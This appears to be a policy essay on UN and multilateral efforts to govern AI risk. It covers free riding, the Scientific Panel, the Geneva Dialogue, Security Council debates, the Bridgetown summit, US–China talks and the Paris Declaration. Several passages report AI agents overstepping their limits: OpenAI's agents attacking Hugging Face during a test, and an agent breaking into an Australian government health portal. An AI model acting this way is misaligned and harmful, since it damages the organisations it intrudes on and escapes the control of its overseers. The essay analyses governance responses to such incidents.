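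A weak agreement sometimes leads to a stronger one. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on chemicals, but the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. The 1992 climate convention also set no binding limits, and the Kyoto Protocol that followed achieved much less than the Montreal Protocol. Supporters of a new AI declaration therefore can't assume that it will develop as the ozone agreements did.

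#### Pooled evidence

Sharing evidence can greatly reduce the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, there was a 50 per cent chance that at least one of four well-meaning agents would go ahead with a harmful action. If they averaged their estimates and all acted on the average, the chance of the action going ahead would fall to about 2 per cent, because their errors would tend to cancel out.

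The UN could organise this through a scientific panel. But the calculation assumes that states report honestly and that their errors are independent, an assumption the curse shares. Better evidence also doesn't stop a state that knowingly accepts the danger in return for an advantage.

Scientific consensus can also take too long. In *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof' Our Global Governance System*, written for the UN's university, Day (2024) observes that after 40 years of research on human-caused climate change, governments at the 2023 climate conference still couldn't agree to phase out fossil fuels. He thinks demanding the same certainty about existential risks is unrealistic, because there are no repeated examples to learn from. A panel can partly avoid this problem by reporting how likely experts think a danger is and why they disagree, instead of waiting for them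 to agree.

#### Legitimacy

A government may accept a proposal from the UN that it would reject from a rival. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that an organisation with some independence from its members can do things on their behalf that would be unacceptable if any single state did them. They called one version of this "laundering". For example, a state may reject a rival's inspectors as spies but admit inspectors who report to an international body.

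A dispute between France and New Zealand shows the value and limits of a neutral party. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a ship belonging to the environmental group Greenpeace, in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. New Zealand imprisoned two of the agents. Neither government wanted to give in, so in 1986 they asked the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to settle the matter and promised to accept his ruling. He told France to apologise and pay $7 million, and New Zealand to transfer the agents to a French military base in the Pacific for three years. France paid but brought both agents home early.

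This kind of help is useful when both sides want a settlement but conceding would do either one too much harm. It doesn't help when one side prefers no settlement. It also requires the UN to appear impartial. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The United Nations at Eighty*, a collection of essays from think tanks around the world, two Israeli contributors argue that the UN has been biased over the war in Gaza and that this has destroyed trust in its neutrality. Other governments would strongly disagree. But a state that sees the UN as biased is unlikely to trust it with inspections, whether or not the charge is fair.

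#### Working through others

An organisation with little money can also recruit others to do the work, which Abbott, Snidal and two colleagues call "orchestration". It finds groups that already share its aims, gives them information, approval or practical help, and lets them influence the companies or governments it wants to reach. The UN Environment Programme did this when it supported the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for companies to report their environmental effects.

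A UN body could endorse a DNA-synthesis screening standard written by scientists and companies, and encourage customers to buy only from suppliers that follow it. This would cost far less than running an inspectorate. But participation would be voluntary, so the standard may improve the practices of fairly careful suppliers without reaching the careless supplier that a determined attacker would buy from.

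#### New norms

Over a longer period, the UN may change what governments consider acceptable. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described this process in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). First, campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt a new standard. Once roughly a third of states have done so, including some whose participation is essential, others follow quickly because they care about their reputation or want to belong. Eventually most people take the standard for granted.

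About 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and 124 had accepted it by December. The case is less encouraging for the UN as a forum, because Canada and its partners negotiated the ban outside the UN after consensus-based talks there had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries bordering Russia began to leave because they feared an attack.

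Norms can make free riding embarrassing, and that may change behaviour when contributing requires little sacrifice. They are much weaker when a state believes its security is at stake. A landmine ban with 160 members protects many civilians even though some large powers have not joined. But a norm against reckless AI development might protect nobody if just one of the few states able to ignore it did so.

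### When the great powers lose interest

Two German contributors to the Council on Foreign Relations collection observe that major states increasingly prefer other forums or direct talks. In January 2026 Trump created a Board of Peace, which he chairs, and gave himself a veto over almost everything it does. Guterres replied that only the Security Council could legally require all states to comply with decisions on peace and security.

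This indifference matters more for some public goods than for others. The UN can help a poor country improve its disease surveillance without American or Chinese leadership, as long as somebody pays, but it can't coordinate restraint in frontier AI development without the states where the developers are based.

The great powers have not entirely lost interest in the UN. The United States could have let its General Assembly vote lapse in 2026 but made a large payment that preserved it. The Congressional Research Service also reports that many members of Congress worry about China's growing influence in the UN, which gives the United States a selfish reason to stay involved. Selim Yenel, a Turkish contributor to the same collection of essays, points out that the international postal and telegraph unions are older than the UN and still operate, because states cannot handle those matters alone.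 Rival governments may decide that they cannot handle some AI risks alone either, such as incidents that cross borders, even if they refuse to discuss limits on their most powerful systems.

### From *Our Common Agenda* to the Pact for the Future

The UN had been using the language of global public goods for two decades when Guterres made it central to his plans. His report *Our Common Agenda*, published in September 2021, argued that when states fail to provide such goods, the result is global public "bads", meaning serious risks, some of them existential. It named biological attacks, nuclear war and technologies that escape effective regulation among the possible causes of extreme harm. It also called for rules to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". Toby Ord, whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, was among the outside experts who advised on the report.

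Day also starts from the free-rider argument. He divides proposals for governing existential risks into those for a central authority, a scientific body and an official voice for the future. He says that no serious politician would now propose a world government, and quotes the scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter's judgement that one would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

Governments spent the next three years negotiating over Guterres's ideas. At a summit in New York in September 2024, they adopted the Pact for the Future, together with a Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations, none of which is a treaty.

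| Proposal in *Our Common Agenda* | Result |
|---|---|
| A declaration on future generations | States adopted it |
| A special envoy for future generations | States only "took note" of the idea |
| A new role for the Trusteeship Council, as a forum acting for future generations | States did not take it up |
| An Emergency Platform for global crises | States asked Guterres to consider ways to improve the UN's response, within his existing authority |
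| A laboratory to study long-term trends and risks | Guterres set up a network of UN staff and experts |
| A digital agreement that would cover AI | States adopted it and promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |

Most proposals that required only statements or meetings survived, but most that would have created a new authority did not. The Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to independence, has been inactive since 1994. Giving it a new purpose would probably have required an amendment to the UN Charter, which all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify.

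#### Fear of too much authority

The Emergency Platform would have temporarily brought together governments, UN agencies, companies and other groups after a shock on the scale of a pandemic. But in 2023 Guterres asked for standing authority to activate it automatically in a sufficiently large crisis. Governments that valued their sovereignty had reason to worry about an unelected official deciding what counted as an emergency, who would attend and when it was over.

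The power to call a meeting does not include the power to give orders, and every state could have ignored what the platform recommended, which largely answers this worry. Setting the agenda is still a form of power, though, especially during a crisis, when governments have little time to consider alternatives. A fixed time limit and an Assembly vote on any extension would have been a reasonable safeguard. Accountability is a greater concern with the Security Council, where fifteen governments can make rules for 193 countries and the five with vetoes can exempt themselves.

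Weak global bodies are less likely to abuse their power but also less able to prevent a catastrophe. An agency strong enough to stop a determined state from building a dangerous AI system would need intrusive powers of inspection, and people would reasonably ask who controlled the inspectors. The UN currently avoids that problem because its limited powers leave most enforcement to its members.

#### What the AI advisers proposed

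Guterres also appointed an advisory body of 39 experts on AI from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, three days before states adopted the Pact. The experts examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as those of the G7 and the Council of Europe. Only seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none. The experts' main argument for a UN role was this uneven participation. They were arguing about legitimacy, since countries that have no say in the rules may see little reason to follow them.

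*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and other capacity building, a global fund, a data framework, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The panel would pool evidence, and the dialogue would make bargaining easier and let states declare their intentions. The fund would pay to help countries that lack computing power and expertise. Of the seven proposals, it is the closest to the side payments that brought poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol on ozone.

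The experts also considered an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one yet. If the risks became more serious, they wrote, states might need an institution able to monitor developers, verify compliance and enforce rules. Waiting lets states learn which dangers the agency has to control before they settle its design. But this works only if there is time to build the agency after the risks become clear, and countries took years to negotiate much less intrusive bodies.

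In the Global Digital Compact, states promised to create the panel and the dialogue, but they asked Guterres only for options for voluntary funding and left data to a working group. The parts of the plan that could help states share information therefore advanced faster than the parts that required them to pay, as the theory of free riding would predict.

#### Does the declaration change anything?

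The Declaration on Future Generations promises to take account of people who don't yet exist, but it gives nobody the right to bring a claim on their behalf. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, issued a similar declaration in 1997, warning that the existence of humankind was under threat. It is hard to find a government that changed its policy as a result.

Critics can argue that declarations are worse than useless because they let leaders appear to act. Day similarly complains that global governance as a whole produces "endless acts of coordination" but little deeper change. Declarations can do harm if a government postpones its own safety measures while it waits for the UN. But a state that would otherwise have done nothing loses little by signing one, and its citizens may later use the text to demand more.

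Campaigners will have a chance to do so in 2028, when the General Assembly is due to review progress on the declaration. A government with nothing to report will face no penalty, so the review's effect will depend largely on whether voters and journalists pay attention. The UN may also have fewer people to prepare for the review, since it has cut 3,116 posts from its regular budget, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). The two German contributors to the Council on Foreign Relations collection warned in 2025 that pressure to save money could distract from carrying out the Pact.

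## What has UN convening on AI achieved so far?

By the end of November 2026, UN meetings had brought many more governments into discussions of AI and given all of them a common source of scientific evidence. There was little sign that the meetings had changed how any state or company develops AI, or raised the money that poorer countries want. Bringing governments into discussions is the easiest of these results to achieve, because they give up nothing by taking part. Producing shared evidence takes more work, but governments can still ignore it, whereas changing how AI is developed or raising money requires someone to give something up.

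### More leaders are talking about AI

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that 135 countries had mentioned AI, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. The two counts may define a mention differently, but by either count roughly two-thirds of the speakers raised AI.

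UN meetings probably explain little of this increase. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, yet only five delegations raised AI in the 2022 debate. Chatbots became popular soon afterwards, and the steepest rise came in the year AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

Speakers who mention AI don't necessarily want the UN to act on it. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Donald Trump told the Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. A count of mentions includes him along with the leaders who want common rules.

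### The Scientific Panel

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025 without a vote. Its 40 members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Their annual reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it.

More than 2,600 people applied to join. Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may have the same nationality or employer. The co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, are Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

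The Assembly approved the appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No state has a veto in the Assembly, so the American objection could not stop the Panel from starting work. But the Panel has no right to examine unreleased AI systems, most of which are American, so it depends on what companies and outside evaluators choose to publish.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The National describes other findings from the report. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models,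 which many other countries cannot independently evaluate. The Panel also linked severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs, accurate or not.

Specialists already knew most of this. The report is more useful to a government that has no AI experts of its own and would distrust the same findings from an American company or a Chinese ministry. The Panel's members come from 37 countries, so they are harder to dismiss as representatives of one side.

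The Panel acknowledged that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Ressa said that the Panel included only findings with broad scientific agreement. This caution adds to the problem. If 25 of the 40 members expected a particular danger within five years and 15 did not, the report would leave it out, even though a minister who knew about the split would have good reason to prepare.

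The Panel's shorter briefs on urgent subjects partly make up for the slow annual cycle. The preliminary report came out ten days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, and by late September the Panel had published a brief explaining the attack to governments. OpenAI and METR had already released their own accounts in August, so the brief added authority and reach more than new facts. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. It is too early to expect much effect on national policies before then.

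### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations describes it as a platform where governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss cooperation and share best practices. It cannot make rules. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, covers just under three hours, which is less than a minute for each of the 193 UN members.

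allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Guterres later said 111 of the countries in Geneva had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. This is hard to take literally, since every UN member could join the 2024 negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, which dealt with AI. He may have meant initiatives like the seven his advisers examined that year, since 118 countries had taken part in none of them. If so, the Dialogue was the first such meeting that most of those 118 countries attended.

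The Dialogue achieved less in agreed measures. In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested that the Dialogue aim for a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". The first annex would have been a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared categories of risk and thresholds for what developers had to disclose. In November, Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing something similar. The Dialogue did what the Assembly had asked, which was only to hold discussions, but it fell well short of the Center's proposal.

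#### Technical standards

Work on technical standards may have more practical effect. In the same week, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, hosted the launch of an initiative to develop shared tests for AI models. It builds on a benchmarking standard that the ITU adopted in March 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, leads this effort. He also quotes the ITU's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, who considers binding global rules essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

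A voluntary standard can change what companies do if their customers ask them to meet it. The people who write the standard also gain power, because they choose the tests that determine which systems count as safe. If the American government stays out of this work, American companies may eventually have to pass tests that Chinese institutions designed. The United States therefore has a selfish reason to take part, even if it sees little value in the UN itself.

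The UN also launched an AI for Good Global Commission, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. It has no members from the American or Chinese governments, and campaigners complained that it left out civil society and universities. Its model is the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. In the 15 years since, the share of people online has more than doubled, though Stokel-Walker notes that a quarter of the world's population is still offline. Nobody knows how much of the increase, if any, the commission's advocacy caused.

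### Whose risks come first?

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN collected about 1,500 written submissions. Governments gave priority to building their own capacity, meaning the computers, skills and institutions they need to use and check AI. Most other groups put safety first.

The disagreement is older than the Dialogue. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg in another interview that Western governments and campaigners first treated AI mainly as a human rights issue, while developing countries wanted to discuss how it could speed up their growth. When negotiators on the Compact raised AI safety, some developing countries asked whether it was a pretext for denying them access. Dwan says some suspected a repeat of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five states could keep their nuclear weapons while the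 others promised never to acquire any.

A government can rank capacity first without thinking that loss of control is unlikely. If no company in its country builds frontier AI, it can do very little about that danger, but it can make immediate use of a data centre or a team of trained engineers. It can also keep these benefits for its own citizens, whereas protection from a worldwide AI disaster would reach them even if their government had never asked for it. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what governments hope to get from the UN than of which dangers they fear most.

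Dependence on foreign technology is a safety problem too. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six, according to figures that Gill cites in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Models also perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A developer in California that tests only in English may never discover these faults.

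The attack on Hugging Face shows how safeguards in one country can hinder defenders elsewhere. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, said the company had used a Chinese model to fight off the attack because comparable American tools had more restrictions. A hospital or bank in a poor country could face the same restrictions, with less money and fewer experts to work around them.

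Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants small states to have some control over the AI systems they buy. She thinks an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacks a bank in Barbados, and her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. Barbados could write a shut-off clause into its own contracts without waiting for the UN, but with fewer than 300,000 people, it has little bargaining power with a large AI company unless many other countries make the same demand.

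Developing countries also have less leverage than they had in the ozone negotiations. China and India could have undone much of the progress on ozone by producing CFCs for their own growing markets, so rich countries had a strong reason to pay them to switch to substitutes. A country that cannot build frontier AI cannot make a comparable threat. It can offer access to its market, its votes at the UN and adoption of common standards, which may be enough to attract some help but not to make a leading developer slow down.

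Dwan sees growing agreement that governments need to discuss safety and risk management, including among countries that used to be suspicious of the idea. Gill encourages this agreement by arguing that risks arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions, not only at the frontier. This broad view of risk gives more governments a reason to attend, but leaves less time to discuss the few developers whose mistakes could harm everyone.

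### The Security Council

France used its month as president of the Security Council to call a meeting on AI on 23 September. The Council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including possible loss of human control. Bengio, Delangue, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the members.

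All five permanent members, any of which could veto a binding decision, also gave their views. The table combines accounts from 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

| Permanent member | Its main point | The international cooperation it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to stop | Sharing best practices, with no global regulator |
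| China | Development and security matter equally | Emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with the UN as the main channel |
| France | AI must not advance faster than people's ability to control it | Common rules within the UN |
| Britain | Governments must make sure that AI is safe and that companies are open | Attention to AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Russia | Each state should decide how to keep AI under human control | Inclusive talks between governments, based on consensus |

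Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, represented the United States and said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had rejected global governance of AI just as firmly in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, and a year of incidents and warnings had not changed that part of the American position. But he said that the UN should help countries share best practices and build their own capacity. The Assembly gave the Global Dialogue much the same task, so the United States objects more to a governing role the UN might take on than to most of its current work on AI.

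China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) gives the fullest account of his speech. He wanted developing countries to have a greater say, and he criticised exclusive "small circles" that make other countries choose sides. The criticism was probably aimed at the United States and its allies, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Fu announced no limits on Chinese developers, but he invited countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China has promoted. China can therefore support a central role for the UN while building an institution where it has more influence.

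The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global system for governing AI. France also argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that they could use for harm. This argument matters legally as well as practically, because the Security Council's binding powers cover threats to international peace, not the regulation of technology in general.

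The four invited speakers agreed with one another more than the permanent members did. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), all four called for better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio wanted governments to agree on what counts as an incident. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents did. Altman and Amodei supported common standards for testing, and Amodei also proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which he thought every country could accept.

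The meeting produced no international agreement, as RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* notes. Two days later, the United States and China announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, which is close to what the speakers had requested. But Arab News reported that the two governments had been discussing such a system before Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, so the Council briefing probably didn't prompt the announcement. OpenAI's decision that week to pause work on its most capable models wasn't a result of the briefing either, because it followed an incident in the company's own training on 20 September.

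The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for common minimum requirements for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. He described three dangers to peace: the use of AI to select targets in war, the spread of falsehoods, and a race driven by profit and rivalry between states. He also said that only humans should ever decide to use nuclear weapons.

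Fu's speech in that debate was close to the one he gave in September. He warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Speakers restated familiar positions, but the debate gave Guterres a chance to promote a proposal he had launched the day before in Barbados.

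### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Mottley hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. The organisers never planned to negotiate a text, and the agenda left out military uses of AI. Before the meeting, the organisers expected company executives, heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat, some Chinese experts, and ministers from Norway and Finland, which had recently led a call for control of frontier AI.

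The summit ended with a Call to Action from the hosts. The Berliner Zeitung describes it as a political appeal, not an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The Call to Action mainly asks for a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI, which would include common approaches to testing, basic requirements for openness, independent evaluation of advanced models, and reporting of serious incidents across borders. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. Each country would use it to build its own system, compatible with the others.

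Guterres's quoted requests to member states differ in how much they ask for. UN News, in a report carried by allAfrica, quotes him asking them to "begin discussions". Agence France-Presse quotes him asking them to develop the framework over the following year, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. One meeting would satisfy the first request, while developing the framework in a year would be very fast by UN standards, even for a non-binding text.

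Compatible testing could save a lot of money. If a thorough test of a model costs $2 million and 50 countries each run it, they spend $100 million to learn much the same thing, when they could all rely on one trusted test. The framework would still need many countries to have their own testers for local languages, because a model's behavior in French is a poor guide to its behavior in Barbadian creole.

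Independent evaluation is the hardest part of the proposal because an evaluator needs access to a model before its release, and only the developer or its government can grant that. Altman and Amodei have promised to admit outside evaluators, so their companies might cooperate voluntarily. The framework would add little protection from a developer that refused, unless its home country made evaluation compulsory.

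#### A fund without donors

Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The Call to Action seeks initial commitments of around $3 billion but names no donors. Split evenly among the 118 countries that took part in none of the seven earlier AI initiatives, that would be about $25 million each, which could pay for a good national team of testers and incident responders but not for a large data centre. At the end of September, the United States alone owed the UN more than $4 billion in compulsory dues, so the prospects for a large voluntary fund are poor.

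Such a fund faces the usual free-rider problem, but donors may still pay for projects that also benefit them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI needed to spread faster in the global South. Faster adoption there would also bring Microsoft more customers. Projects to expand access may therefore attract money more easily than safety testing, which could lead a customer to reject a product. A UN network of 27 centres already works on AI capacity in five regions, so the fund, if financed, could build on existing work.

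#### Who will carry it forward?

Guterres leaves office five weeks after the summit. He said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, but his successor need not follow the advice, and the Security Council was still struggling to choose a successor. A new Secretary-General who needs American support and dues may prefer a less contentious priority.

The process doesn't depend entirely on one official. Gill told Goldberg that governments could take up the ideas at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, at a Swiss summit on AI in June and at the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The G20 summit comes after Guterres's year ends. The Dialogue in May will be the first real test, because governments will have had six months to decide whether they want a framework.

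### What happened with autonomous weapons

UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, show what can happen when the UN keeps convening without the consent of the great powers. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, warned about these weapons in a report to the Human Rights Council. The following year the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, began discussing autonomous weapons.

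The talks have produced some common language. In 2019 the convention's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But in December 2021 a major conference ended with only an agreement to keep talking. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica*.

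Guterres wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening them at that year's conference, and most countries supported work towards a treaty. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations.

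The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. Even if each had only a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one did. In practice, some of the same military powers have resisted a treaty for years because they want to develop these weapons. Two more years of talks won't remove that motive, so supporters have less reason to hope that trying again will work than they would if objections were random.

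Meanwhile, activists say that armies have already used armed drones that can strike targets independently. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the November outcome a "significant achievement", and it gives diplomats a text to work on. Thirteen years of meetings may also have made governments more cautious, although no one can observe what they would have done without the talks.

Coordination on civilian AI has somewhat better prospects than coordination on autonomous weapons. Leading developers have asked for common tests and incident reporting, and a company can share safety test results without giving up its product. States can also use a voluntary framework that others haven't approved. But a limit on the most capable systems would face much the same resistance as a limit on autonomous weapons, because those systems also have military uses and the United States and China,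 which lead in building them, would have to accept it.

Supporters of a weapons treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as the countries that banned landmines did, where no opponent could block the text. Opponents could still refuse to sign and keep their weapons.

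## Would a smaller group of states do better?

A smaller group of states can agree faster than the UN, and for some tasks it is enough. Two governments can warn each other about AI accidents, and a few rich ones could pay for safety research that helps everyone. But a small group can restrain a careless developer only if the developer's own government takes part, or if the group controls something the developer needs. In late 2026, the two states with the most power over frontier AI promised each other very little, while a larger group promised more but had less power to carry it out.

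### Who has to take part?

By the Scientific Panel's figures, the United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for 15 per cent. A treaty between the two would therefore cover 90 per cent of that computing power, while a treaty among the other 191 UN members would cover at most 10 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide to who matters, because companies can rent computing power in other countries, and a weakest-link good depends on the least careful developer, however small its share.

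The list of states that matter may also grow. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years, which many companies and most governments could afford. An agreement between today's leaders would gain time, but its members would eventually have to admit new developers or find a way to keep dangerous systems from them. Newcomers who had no say in the rules may not want to follow them.

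A pact between the United States and China also leaves out most of the people at risk, since the two countries have about 21 per cent of the world's population. If the value of protection is proportional to population, a precaution worth 100 to the world is worth about 21 to the two countries together. Governments that counted only their own citizens would reject it if it cost 30, even though the world as a whole would gain 70. The two governments might also agree to keep powerful models from everyone else, which some developing countries already suspect is what "AI safety" means.

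### Four arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who belongs | Main promise | Checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | To discuss risks and warn each other of serious incidents | None announced | No published definition of a serious incident |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Common evaluation methods, incident reporting and ways to shut systems down | Some independent evaluation, but no penalties | The American and Chinese governments did not sign |
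| Norwegian–Finnish call | 22 countries at its adoption | To keep AI under human control | None reported | Little hold over American or Chinese developers |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Public testing bodies | To make tests of advanced AI comparable | Members can compare results, but need developers' consent to test unreleased models | China was not a founding member |

#### The United States and China

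Beijing confirmed in May that China and the United States would hold formal talks on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Officials held a first dialogue shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At that summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their separate announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

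US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He gave no starting date for the channel and didn't explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control but not to limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Joe Biden agreed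 in 2024 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appears broader, but nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a notable change for a president who had resisted regulation. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Four days before the announcement, his government had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

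The incident channel is the most concrete result, but both governments would have to make domestic changes before they could use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need to make its large AI companies report serious incidents to the government. The two sides would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The attack on Hugging Face shows why company reporting matters. If the target had been Chinese, Washington could not have warned Beijing until a week after the attack ended, when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

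A warning would also be more believable if it came early. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its hospital network has to decide whether it is seeing an accident or an attack. The other government will call it an accident in either case, so that claim is weak evidence once the agent has been found. But an attacker would rarely alert its victim before the victim had noticed anything, so an early warning is good evidence of an accident. The channel could therefore help prevent a crisis that neither side wants, even though it would not slow the race.

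A channel between the United States and China would not help a third country such as Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal in 2026, because the channel gives neither government a duty to inform Australia.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. That would also explain why the two governments agreed to exchange warnings, which requires little sacrifice, but did not limit the pace of development.

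#### The Paris Declaration

Leaders from nine countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. BetaKit reported six governments and ten companies, but the declaration's official list is a better guide. Google, Meta and Chinese companies are not on the list.

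Signing up companies directly partly makes up for the absence of their governments. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the world's most capable systems, so their promises may matter more than those of several of the states. They and the other developers agreed to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to maintain ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use is important because a rule limited to released products would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test.

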